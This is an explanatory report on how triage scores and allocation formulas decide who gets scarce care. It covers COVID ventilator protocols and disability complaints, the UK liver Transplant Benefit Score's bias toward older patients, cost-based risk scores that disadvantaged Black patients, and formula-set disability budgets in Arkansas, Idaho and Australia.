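| Stable kidney disease, creatinine of 4 | 5 + 3 = 8 | Second | 2 |

The extra points for the patient who has never spoken are a mistake, because a lifelong inability to speak does not by itself make pneumonia more deadly. Removing those points is fairer to that patient and should also save more lives. Some of the kidney patient's 3 points may be justified, because chronic kidney disease raises the risk of dying from COVID-19, but SOFA does not distinguish that risk from the danger of sudden kidney failure.

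### Four complaints in the United States

Alabama's criteria described people with "severe or profound mental retardation", an old term for intellectual disability, as "unlikely candidates for ventilator support". Under the same paragraph, staff were to go by a patient's earlier functioning and expected recovery, not by diagnosis. But it defined functioning to include social, intellectual and professional life, none of which determines whether a ventilator will work. Staff were also to consider how likely it was that survival would "produce a functional recovery", so the plan's objective went beyond saving lives.

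The Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and The Arc, a national disability organisation, complained to the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), the state had issued new guidelines in February 2020, but the 2010 criteria were still on some of its websites and it was unclear whether they still applied. On 8 April, HHS announced that Alabama had agreed to take down the 2010 criteria and state publicly that they were not in effect. Alabama also promised not to single out particular disabilities or use age cut-offs.

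Pennsylvania's guidelines used a score, which made the problem less obvious. The 3 April complaint alleged that the guidelines gave patients with specific impairments lower priority and relied on existing disabilities instead of assessing each patient. According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020), the state removed those criteria within two weeks and required individual assessments using the best available medical evidence.

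Tennessee's disputed document dated from 2016, the Associated Press (2020) reported. The Lawyers' Committee's *Examining How Crisis Standards of Care May Lead to Intersectional Medical Discrimination* quotes the clause that excluded people with advanced neuromuscular diseases, such as spinal muscular atrophy, if they needed a long-term ventilator or help with daily living. Needing help to wash or dress is a poor guide to whether someone will survive an infection. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) lists the changes the state made that June. The state dropped the exclusions, told staff to consider only the risk of imminent death, and required them to adjust the survival score where a disability would distort it. It also barred hospitals from giving away a ventilator that a patient had brought from home. According to The Arc's *Resolution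 of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar*, Tennessee was the first state to explicitly rule out considering longer-term survival.

According to the complaint, Utah's plan excluded people with cystic fibrosis, dementia and advanced neuromuscular disease. In August 2020 the state replaced its exclusions based on age, disability and functional impairment with individual assessment, and made most of the same changes as Tennessee. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) reports that Utah also prohibited pressuring patients to give up life-sustaining treatment and imposing blanket do-not-resuscitate policies to save resources.

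HHS closed all four cases without finding any state liable, so no court tested the agency's reading of the law. Other states still adopted similar terms. The Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2021) records them in Arizona, North Carolina and parts of Texas.

### Surviving the illness or living long afterwards

HHS guidance from February 2022 allows a hospital to give lower priority to a patient who is likely to die soon even with aggressive treatment, as long as it applies the same rule to patients without disabilities. The hospital may not consider a patient's expected quality of life or long-term life expectancy. An existing disability may affect priority only if it is severe enough to stop the treatment from working or to prevent the patient from surviving until discharge or shortly afterwards.

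HHS reasoned that the shortage is temporary, and that how long a patient lives after leaving hospital has little to do with whether a ventilator works. Long-term survival forecasts are also unreliable, since intensive care doctors are rarely experts in the life expectancy of every condition their patients have. The guidance gives cerebral palsy as its example of when staff must adjust the coma scale, and suggests that some disabled patients may need extra time on a ventilator before staff judge whether it is helping.

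In effect, hospitals may count lives but not life-years or QALYs, so patients A, B and C would rank equally if they were equally likely to leave hospital alive. A disabled patient can still rank lower if their condition actually reduces their chance of surviving the infection.

The regulators also departed from the goal of saving the most lives in one respect. Utah stopped using the expected length of treatment to set priorities, because disabled and older patients may need longer. This protects people who recover slowly, but it can reduce the total number of lives saved. If one patient needs a ventilator for 20 days, and two others could use it for 10 days each, treating the two would save more lives.

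### How well did SOFA predict death?

A triage rule can save the most lives only if it distinguishes patients who are likely to survive from those who are not. Researchers often test this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. A coin toss would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

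In *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024) compared SOFA with age alone in 2,648 adults with COVID-19 at the five hospitals of the Yale New Haven system. They used each patient's highest SOFA score from the first 24 hours.

| Patients | AUC for SOFA | AUC for age |
|---|---|---|
| All COVID-19 admissions (2,648) | 0.679 | 0.795 |
| COVID-19 patients in intensive care (642) | 0.562 | 0.698 |
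| Intensive care patients, 2014–15 (75,601) | 0.735 | 0.628 |

SOFA may have predicted death no better than chance for COVID-19 patients in intensive care, since its margin of error included 0.5. It predicted death better than age did in the patients from 2014 and 2015, which suggests that the new disease was the reason for its poor performance. Many guidelines treated a score of 6 or more as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive. But only 33% of the COVID-19 patients with such scores died, and mortality passed 50% only among those with scores of 12 or more.

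*Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model*, a larger study of 15,112 patients at 86 US centres, also found that SOFA before intubation did worse than age. The main contrary result comes from *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction*, which found an AUC of 0.883 in 320 patients at one hospital. That study is too small to outweigh the others, and only 111 of its patients were intubated.

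Reassessing patients may improve triage. *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality* reports an AUC of 0.57 for the first SOFA score and 0.77 for the average over the whole stay in intensive care. But that average isn't available when a patient arrives, and it includes scores from the days just before death, when the outcome is easier to predict.

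The evidence on race is mixed. The Network for Public Health Law cites a 2021 study that found SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients compared with White patients. Sherak and colleagues found no significant difference in how well SOFA predicted deaths among Black and White patients with COVID-19. But an earlier analysis of patients at the same hospitals found that Black patients had 1.5 times the odds of scoring 6 or more, after adjustment for age and several illnesses. A cut-off at 6 would therefore have given more of them lower priority, although most patients above it survived. Sherak and colleagues did not report results for disabled patients, so their study cannot show how often problems like the one with the coma scale would have changed a decision.

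### Who would have received the ventilators?

*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) tested six triage rules on the records of 3,707 hospital admissions in and around Rochester, New York. All these patients had received ventilators, and about 73% survived. The simulation paired them at random, gave each pair one ventilator, and assumed that the patient without it died. It repeated this 1,000 times for each rule.

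| Rule | Survivors per 1,000 patients | Extra lives compared with a lottery | Black patients treated | White patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 363 | 0 | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Maryland: SOFA bands, points for severe illness | 371 | 8.5 | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| New York: SOFA bands | 376 | 13 | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| SOFA score alone | 380 | 17 | 51.8% | 49.7% |
| Colorado: SOFA bands, points for illness and age | 389 | 26 | 56.5% | 47.8% |
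| Youngest age band first | 392 | 29 | 59.8% | 46.6% |

With perfect foresight, a hospital in this simulation could have saved about 100 more lives per 1,000 patients than a lottery. New York's rule achieved about an eighth of that gain, and the age rule achieved less than a third. The charts in a later *Correction* (2024) show that the rules differed most at about this level of shortage.

Maryland's rule, which added points for conditions likely to cause death within a year, saved fewer lives than New York's. This may be because patients with higher scores for other illnesses were slightly more likely to survive, once the researchers accounted for age and SOFA, possibly because doctors were already offering ventilators only to the chronically ill patients with the best chances. In this hospital system, penalising long-term illness probably reduced the number of lives saved as well as disadvantaging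 disabled people.

Putting younger patients first saved the most lives and by far the most life-years, about 3,400 per 1,000 patients compared with roughly 420 under New York's and Maryland's rules. It also gave more ventilators to Black patients, who were younger on average (56, compared with 64 for White patients). These gains depended on giving older patients lower priority. According to HHS, US rules generally prohibit hospitals from naming age as a reason for lower priority, even as one factor among many, with a narrow exception when age stands in for necessary information that a programme cannot practically measure in each patient. Regulators thus accept saving lives as an aim but restrict the use of age, the best single predictor in this simulation.

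The simulation left out reassessment, and its patients came from one hospital system. Walsh and colleagues have since built a more realistic model from the records of 2,365 ventilated patients in New York City. It includes the reassessments the protocols require and runs each of eight strategies 10,000 times. Their 2026 paper describes only the method and leaves the survival results for a later publication.

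### England's frailty scale

On 20 March 2020, NICE told hospitals in England to assess every adult on admission with the Clinical Frailty Scale. The scale, which Canadian researchers developed for older people, runs from 1 for very fit to 9 for terminally ill. Under NICE's flowchart, doctors were to question whether intensive care was appropriate for patients who scored 5 or more. The guideline addressed who would benefit from intensive care, but NICE published it as hospitals prepared for a shortage of beds.

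The scale rates people largely by how much help they need. Someone who needed help with shopping or transport could score 5, and someone who depended on others for all personal care scored 7. A healthy 25-year-old with a learning disability could therefore get the same score as an 85-year-old in serious decline. Disability charities and families objected, and a law firm threatened court action. On 25 March, NICE said that doctors should not use the scale for younger people, or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism, and should assess those patients individually. US regulators had asked for adjustments to a score, whereas NICE exempted whole groups of patients from the scale. It still applied to older people without such disabilities.

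### Germany's two rulings

German medical societies advised doctors in 2020 to give priority to the patients most likely to survive intensive care, and to treat frailty and other serious illnesses as signs of a poor outlook. Nine disabled and chronically ill people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had failed to protect them. In December 2021 the court ruled largely in their favor. It accepted the chance of surviving the current illness as a criterion, but saw a risk that doctors would wrongly assume a disability reduced that chance. The constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, so the court told parliament to act without delay.

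The resulting law took effect in December 2022. When an infectious disease caused a shortage, doctors could allocate intensive care only by patients' current and short-term chances of survival. Age, disability and frailty could not count against a patient. If a patient still needed and wanted treatment, the law also prohibited doctors from withdrawing it to treat someone with better chances.

Intensive care and emergency doctors challenged the law, and the court declared its allocation rules void in a decision made in September 2025 and published that November. It held that the rules restricted doctors' professional freedom and that the federal parliament had no power to make them. The federal parliament can legislate to fight infectious diseases, but the court considered these rules a response to a pandemic's consequences. The decision left such rules to Germany's sixteen states. It did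 not reject short-term survival as a criterion or withdraw the 2021 finding that disabled people need protection.

### The case for having a protocol

The usual alternative to a triage protocol is first come, first served, which also favors some patients over others. Walsh and colleagues note that it can disadvantage people who lack transport or good information about the pandemic, or who distrust hospitals, because they tend to arrive later. It also favors people who fall ill early in a wave over those who avoided infection for longer.

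More people may also die under first come, first served, because a patient with almost no chance of recovery keeps the ventilator while someone who would probably have survived goes without. Germany's ban on withdrawing treatment would have had this effect once every bed was full, and doctors challenged it for that reason. However, the argument depends on predicting who will survive. If arrival time has nothing to do with the chance of survival, first come, first served should save about as many people as a lottery when hospitals first hand out ventilators. In the Rochester simulation, New York's protocol improved on that by only 13 lives per 1,000 patients.

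Defenders can also point to what happens when doctors decide without a written rule. The Lawyers' Committee describes the 2020 death of Michael Hickson, a 46-year-old Black man with quadriplegia and a brain injury who had caught COVID-19. In a conversation his wife recorded, a doctor agreed that Hickson had little quality of life because of these disabilities. A court-appointed guardian consulted medical staff and ended his treatment over his wife's objection. The hospital denied that his disabilities or a lack of beds had influenced the decision. His wife had no triage formula to challenge, unlike the disability groups that had challenged the states' written plans.

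## Why did an algorithm meant to save life-years favour older liver patients over younger ones?

The UK's liver scheme is used every week to choose patients, unlike most of the disputed triage plans. Since 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, has ranked adults on a national waiting list by how much longer each could expect to live with a particular donor's liver. Although younger people have the most years to gain, they have done worse than older people who are just as ill, mainly because the calculation covers only the next five years.

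### How the score ranks patients

Before 2018, livers went first to transplant centres by region, and doctors there gave them to the patients with the greatest need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). They usually measured need by UKELD (UK End-stage Liver Disease), a score that combines a few blood tests. In November 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group to compare alternatives. According to its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list.

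The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that such a system can have. It can treat the sickest first, which keeps deaths on the list low. It can get the most use from each liver by choosing whoever will live longest after the operation. Or it can choose the patient for whom the transplant makes the largest difference. The working group recommended the last of these in November 2014, and the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) puts it into numbers:

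TBS = M2 − M1

M2 is the number of days the patient can expect to live over the next five years after receiving this liver, and M1 is the number they can expect to live over the same period without a transplant. Each is the area under a predicted survival curve, cut off at five years.

The predictions use 21 facts about the recipient, such as age, blood tests and the cause of the liver disease, and 7 about the donor. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper NHS Blood and Transplant published in November 2021, reports that statisticians estimated the original M1 from 4,827 people who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012, and the original M2 from 3,484 transplants in the same years. When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates the score for every patient with a compatible blood group and weight. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and the transplant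 centre has 45 minutes to respond. If it declines, the offer passes to the next patient.

The score applies only to livers from donors who died of a brain injury. People with sudden liver failure and some other urgent cases come before anyone on the ordinary list. The scheme also sets aside about one in ten of the remaining livers, at random, for people with "variant syndromes" such as unbearable itching, who are ranked by waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. These livers made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

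### Why older patients score higher

Researchers calculated scores for 1,808 people with chronic liver disease, using 2002–2023 records from the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh and some representative synthetic data. All were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. Older and younger patients had the same median UKELD score, 56, but very different benefit scores.

| Median | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 | Difference |
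|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant (M1) | 263 | 861 | −598 |
| Days alive with a transplant (M2) | 1,599 | 1,573 | +26 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 | +611 |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives 1,336 and 712. These differ slightly from the scores in the last row because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians. Either way, almost all of the gap between the two groups comes from M1. The model predicted that older patients would die much sooner than younger ones without a transplant, and that the two groups would do about equally well with one.

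The algorithm counts only five years of survival, so a 30-year-old who might live for decades with a new liver gets no more credit than a 65-year-old who might live for six years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, which makes M2, the predicted survival with a transplant, high for nearly everyone. If M2 hardly varies, the ranking depends mostly on M1, the predicted survival without one. The score then largely measures urgency, although its designers had promoted it as also accounting for survival after the operation.

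The cap also limits how much a better outlook can raise a younger patient's score. Someone with 861 expected days without a transplant could score at most 1,826 − 861 = 965, even if the operation guaranteed survival for five years. Three-quarters of the older patients in the Edinburgh analysis scored at least 1,116. Some older patients could reach a score that made an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, a sign of very severe disease. The scores used in the United States and the Eurotransplant countries favoured neither age group.

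Better predictions would not remove this disadvantage. The algorithm uses survival over five years as a proxy for the life-years a transplant adds, so even a perfect forecast would leave out any years gained after the fifth. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers chose five years because they lacked data from longer follow-up.

Ordinary prediction problems could also make the 263 and 861 days inaccurate, though it is unclear which age group benefits from the errors. Doctors used to give livers to the sickest patients first, so the records rarely show how long those patients would have lived without one. The statisticians tried to correct for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list, but few people wait more than two years, so there is little evidence for the later part of the M1 curve.

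### Where a longer horizon reverses the order

Suppose a 65-year-old patient would live 0.7 years without a transplant and 12 years with one, while a 35-year-old would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 30 years with one. The survival times without a transplant are close to the Edinburgh medians, and those with a transplant are invented.

| Years counted | Gain for the 65-year-old | Gain for the 35-year-old | Who gets the liver |
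|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 0.7 = 4.3 | 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 | The 65-year-old |
| 10 | 10 − 0.7 = 9.3 | 10 − 2.4 = 7.6 | The 65-year-old |
| 15 | 12 − 0.7 = 11.3 | 15 − 2.4 = 12.6 | The 35-year-old |
| Whole lifetime | 12 − 0.7 = 11.3 | 30 − 2.4 = 27.6 | The 35-year-old |

The order changes when the horizon reaches 13.7 years. Doubling the horizon to ten years would not help the younger patient, because both patients would still be alive then. In a real model, which works with probabilities instead of fixed lifespans, the change would be more gradual. Fifteen-year forecasts would also be less reliable than five-year ones.

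The choice of horizon is therefore a moral choice about whose years count. With a short horizon, preventing a death next year is worth about the same whether the patient is 35 or 65. Many people would defend that, and US regulators took a similar position in the pandemic when they told hospitals not to consider long-term life expectancy in allocating ventilators. With a lifetime horizon, most patients over 60 would rank below younger ones, as patient C did in the first section's example. Young patients would not all benefit equally, since some have another condition, such as cystic fibrosis, that can shorten their lives after a transplant.

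A five-year horizon could be reasonable for a scheme whose stated aim is to prevent deaths on the waiting list. It is harder to justify for a scheme that also promises to maximise life-years, particularly when the horizon was chosen because of the data available.

### How cancer raised predicted survival

Another fault in the score disadvantaged people with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. The score's developers had built separate survival models for patients with and without cancer. Of two otherwise identical patients, the one with cancer could be predicted to survive longer without a transplant, and so get a lower score. People with cancer rarely received livers through the scheme in roughly its first three years.

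In the results paper that accompanied the 2021 methods paper, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme*, statisticians reran the allocation for the 1,194 people on the list in 2018–19. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list, but the original model ranked them first for only 5% of livers.

The algorithm favoured older patients partly because of an obscure technical choice about which joining year to assign new patients. Each survival model starts from a baseline curve for a typical patient and adjusts it for individual differences, including the year the patient joined the list. New patients had joined after the data ended, so the developers had to assign them an earlier year, 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. The curves varied greatly with the year, and the data included few deaths after the second year to make them stable. In ten simulations with different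 data and baseline years, a cancer patient ranked first for between 2% and 24% of livers.

The working group on the update decided to replace these curves with ones based on published survival studies. It judged the candidate replacements on deaths, life-years and how many livers went to cancer patients. It rejected versions in which cancer patients ranked first for less than 10% of livers, and versions in which their share of livers was higher than their share of the waiting list. The version it recommended gave them 15% of livers.

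This was partly a judgement about fairness. In the simulations, expected life fell by about 5%, from 4,086 patient-years under the original model to 3,886 under the recommended one, while deaths and removals for worsening illness barely changed (49 and 48). These totals are rough because they depend on one of the new survival curves being correct. But the group was evidently willing to accept fewer predicted life-years to give cancer patients better access to transplants.

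The group also knew that younger patients would receive fewer livers. In 2018–19, 156 of the 376 people aged 17 to 49 on the list received livers, compared with 131 in the simulation of the recommended version. Among the 394 people aged 60 or over, the number rose from 213 in reality to 252 in the simulation. The paper attributed this to the older age of cancer patients and did not mention the five-year cap. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score on 4 October 2022. In May 2023 it changed the score again so that being in hospital no longer affected the prediction for patients without cancer.

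### A warning in 2015 and a patient's discovery

A patient group identified the problem with the cap in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In comments that Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, the group said that counting only five years would underestimate what younger people gain. It pointed out that children had priority for small livers, while young adults would have to compete with everyone else. It also argued that a long wait does particular damage to people starting a career or a family, which the score did not take into account.

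The issue reached a wider public in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. She had found out by accident that an algorithm would decide her place in the queue. Her liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. Her doctors could not override the score, and there was no appeal against it.

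Meredith then found an online calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, had built with his team. By entering different values, she could see how strongly age affected the result without needing to understand the survival models. A calculator like this could also have exposed the cancer fault, which was hard to see from the models' coefficients because it appeared only when someone compared the two models' predictions for the same patient.

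The newspaper quoted Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, as saying that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant disputed similar claims about people under 40. It said that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers because the score ranked each of them as the patient in the country who would benefit most, and another 285 in that age group had received livers by other routes.

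Those figures show that the score does not exclude younger adults, but they may still get less than their share. At its average rate since 2018, the scheme places roughly 1,000 livers through the score in three years, so the 133 younger recipients would be about 13% of the total. People aged 17 to 39 made up 17% of the waiting list in 2018–19. This comparison is approximate and mixes different years. The figures also leave out how long the 133 had waited and how ill they had become, which was the main concern in the Edinburgh analysis.

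### The case for the scheme

Allen and colleagues, several of whom helped to design or run the scheme, compared its first two years with the period before it. Deaths on the waiting list fell and patients lived longer after joining it, both by more than chance would be likely to produce. Survival after a transplant did not get worse, even though livers went to people in more urgent need.

However, a national list replaced regional allocation when the score began. The list alone could have saved lives by sending livers to very sick patients in areas that previously had too few livers. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the list and a better measure of urgency explain the fall in deaths. If so, the fall is good evidence for the scheme as a whole but weak evidence for its way of measuring benefit.

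Later results are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that, before the scheme began in 2018, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The figure has since ranged from 6% to 12%, so at least one year was slightly worse than before the scheme. The pandemic disrupted part of this period, and the number of usable livers also changes from year to year. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

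The strongest reason to give older patients priority is that more of them die waiting. In the 2018–19 data, 28 of the 394 people aged 60 or over (7%) died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 12 of the 376 aged 17 to 49 (3%). Older people fared worse even though the score already favoured them. Moving livers to younger patients would probably have increased deaths on the waiting list, at least in the short term.

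A younger patient who loses out on one liver may get another later, which is often not true of an older patient close to death. But waiting harms patients in ways that the score leaves out. M1 counts every day alive equally, including days when the patient is too ill to work or leave the house. Unlike the QALY, the score does not count improvements to years that the patient would have lived anyway, so someone who is miserable but unlikely to die soon ranks low.

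### The review and the proposed replacement

A formal review was under way by March 2025, when the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to take part in a survey. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) contains a joint response that seven patient groups sent in April. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. The groups accepted that fewer people had died waiting under the scheme, but wanted it to count quality of life. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." The groups also asked NHS Blood and Transplant to consider giving more weight to years beyond the fifth, now that longer follow-up was available.

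The reviewers presented draft recommendations that September. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft, describes a score that would measure need more broadly, using quality of life and other clinical factors as well as UKELD. The score would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would be able to calculate their own scores and appeal against their priority, whereas the existing national appeals panel deals with people who do not meet the criteria for joining the list.

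In April, the patient groups suggested lengthening the horizon, which would give younger patients credit for the decades they stand to gain. A score that measures need would instead ignore those decades, but if it also ignored age, younger and older patients with similar blood tests would rank closer together. That could remove much of the gap in the Edinburgh data, where disease severity was the same in both groups. It could also lead to more deaths if older patients do die sooner at the same UKELD.

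Narayanan and colleagues are wary of simply deleting age, since removing a sensitive variable from a model often fails to make its results fairer. They suggest collecting better data, or limiting how far recipients' ages may depart from what society considers fair. The review's proposal to include quality of life also poses a practical difficulty, because PSC Support and the reviewers agree that there are too few validated ways to measure it in people waiting for a liver.

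PSC Support also complained that some changes to the current scheme had still not been made more than five years after NHS Blood and Transplant's advisers agreed to them. Until a new system has proved fair, it wants transplant centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because doctors have used these livers to help patients who wait a long time under the score.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reported in November 2025 that statisticians were still examining the likely effects of the recommendations. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work on implementing it would begin. NHS Blood and Transplant does not appear to have announced a replacement score in 2026, and the five-year calculation seems to remain in use.

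On 2 December 2026 the NHS announced that it would give children much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Children had previously ranked behind adults when the donor was 16 or older, and doctors and families had complained that children were waiting five times as long.

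## What happens when the system aims at cost or average use of care?

The liver score is at least meant to measure survival. Insurers and public care programmes often use targets less directly related to health, such as how much a patient will cost next year, or how many days or hours of care similar patients have used.

Payers choose cost or average use of care as targets mainly because they already have the records. A payer has a bill for every service it has covered, all in the same unit. Records of illness are less complete, because a doctor has to see a patient before diagnosing anything. Payers also have to budget for costs, and they can easily check a cost forecast a year later.

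A system that targets cost fails people who get less care than they need. Suppose two people each need $10,000 of care a year, but one gets 90% of it and the other 60%. A perfect cost model would predict $9,000 and $6,000, so the second person would look healthier. A system that targets average use fails people who need more than the average. If a group averages 30 hours of help a week, giving everyone 30 hours leaves a person who needs 45 without a third of their care, even though the group's total is right.

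### A score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published by Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues in 2019, is the best-known study of a cost target. It covers a large teaching hospital that used a commercial risk score to choose patients for a care-management programme, which offers extra nursing and easier access to appointments to people with complex illnesses. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. The score did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients.

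The researchers compared the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with the same scores. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and less well controlled diabetes. They cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so they had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost.

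Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data, changing only the target. The programme would have had the same number of places whichever target was used, but Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Reporters identified the manufacturer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Optum said that hospitals were meant to use the cost score alongside other information and doctors' judgement.

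These patients, like patient D in the first section, needed a different target, but a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer diagnoses as well as lower bills, so the new target probably still understates some people's needs. Neither target measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme, which is presumably what the hospital wanted to know.

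Later audits found similar faults in other tools, but not in all of them. Obermeyer and other colleagues reported in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) that badly chosen targets were common in the tools they had examined with health systems and insurers. *The Impact of Health Care Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Siddique, Tipton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 63 studies and found that some algorithms widened disparities, some narrowed them, and others made no clear difference. Most of these studies were modelling exercises, so there is less evidence about what happened to patients after a hospital changed its target.

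### Formulas for help at home

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for carers who help disabled people wash, dress, eat and get out of bed. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their own judgement to set the hours of care. The state then switched to a formula. A nurse went through more than 280 questions, and software used about 60 of the answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

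Some people's hours of care went up, but many had theirs cut. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32, according to a 2018 article by Colin Lecher in *The Verge*. Nurses could not override the result or explain it.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the case uncovered mistakes in the software. The vendor had used a version that left out diabetes and had miscoded cerebral palsy, which mostly lowered people's hours. The questions could also mislead. Lecher describes an assessor who recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person's foot had been amputated.

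Correcting the code would have helped the people it had misclassified, but not those whose needs were unusual for their group. Researchers had designed the groups to contain people who used similar amounts of care, but in the study that introduced the home-care version in 2000, the groups explained only about a third of the variation in the cost of care. The rest was variation between people in the same group, which a fixed number of hours does not account for.

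In May 2018 a state judge struck down the rule because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice, so the ruling did not depend on any flaw in the formula. In 2019 the state switched to a system that adds up standard times for tasks such as bathing or preparing meals. These times are also averages, but they account for more differences between people than a single figure for a whole group does.

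Idaho used a formula to set yearly budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. After the state changed the formula in 2011, people reported budget cuts of as much as 20 or 30%. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked how the calculation worked, the state called it a trade secret. A court made the state disclose the calculation, which was a spreadsheet.

The state had fitted the formula to past assessments and spending, after discarding about two-thirds of the records because they were incomplete or made no sense. In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that the budgets were so unreliable that they violated people's constitutional right to due process. Under a settlement the following year, Idaho agreed to develop a new method for about 4,000 people and to protect earlier budgets in the meantime. Idaho's problems were mostly bad data and secrecy. The ruling did not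 decide whether a state may use a well-made formula that is right on average but wrong for some individuals.

### Australia's computer-generated budgets

Australia is preparing to use a formula on a much larger scale. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for more than 750,000 people. *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, December 2025) reported how managers had described the new process to staff. An assessor would interview each participant and enter the answers into a tool called I-CAN, which would generate a budget. Staff could accept the assessment or ask for another, but could not change the amount.

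The managers also said that the appeals tribunal would no longer be able to alter a plan and could only order a new assessment by the same agency. In the year to June 2025, people brought 7,132 new cases to the tribunal, and the agency's decision changed in 73% of them. Lyons quoted the agency's reply that this was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would do the assessments. The agency also expected fewer human errors and more consistent plans, and said participants would no longer have to pay for medical reports.

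The change was due to begin in mid-2026. After a public consultation, the government postponed it to 1 April 2027, according to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS rules public consultation on new framework planning*. Adults will start moving to the new system then, and all participants should have moved by December 2030.

The department's *New Framework Planning Rules*, an August 2026 consultation paper, describes setting budgets by several methods rather than a single formula. The interview covers 12 areas of life, such as mobility and self-care, and some people will have further assessments for needs such as epilepsy or home modifications. The budget combines 18 categories of support. The agency will use quotes for complex home modifications, estimated hours for help with daily activities, and set amounts for behaviour support. Unlike a set amount, a quote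 can reflect a person's unusual needs.

A staff member will review each budget before approving the plan. If a participant disputes the assessment report, the paper describes a replacement assessment as the remedy. Participants keep their rights to review and appeal, but the paper does not explain what a tribunal could change. The department promised details of the calculations later in 2026, after testing them in mock assessments.

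On 19 August, Parliament passed a separate law that allows computers to handle some administrative tasks, such as claims and payments (NDIS, 2026). The department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) explains that the agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. In early December, the NDIS (2026) told participants that people would still make decisions that need judgement, "such as on plans". This is compatible with the 2025 briefing if that judgement means accepting or rejecting an assessment.

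The quality of the assessment is also disputed. The department says its method was independently validated, but Weisenberger (2026) disagreed in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, relying on an anonymous tip and an independent researcher's submission to the Senate. Australian services have used I-CAN for about 20 years, but the government plans to use a modified version to set budgets, so evidence that the original describes people's needs well would not be enough to validate the new use. UNSW's commentary *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?* warns that if an assessment missed someone's needs, nobody could correct the resulting budget.

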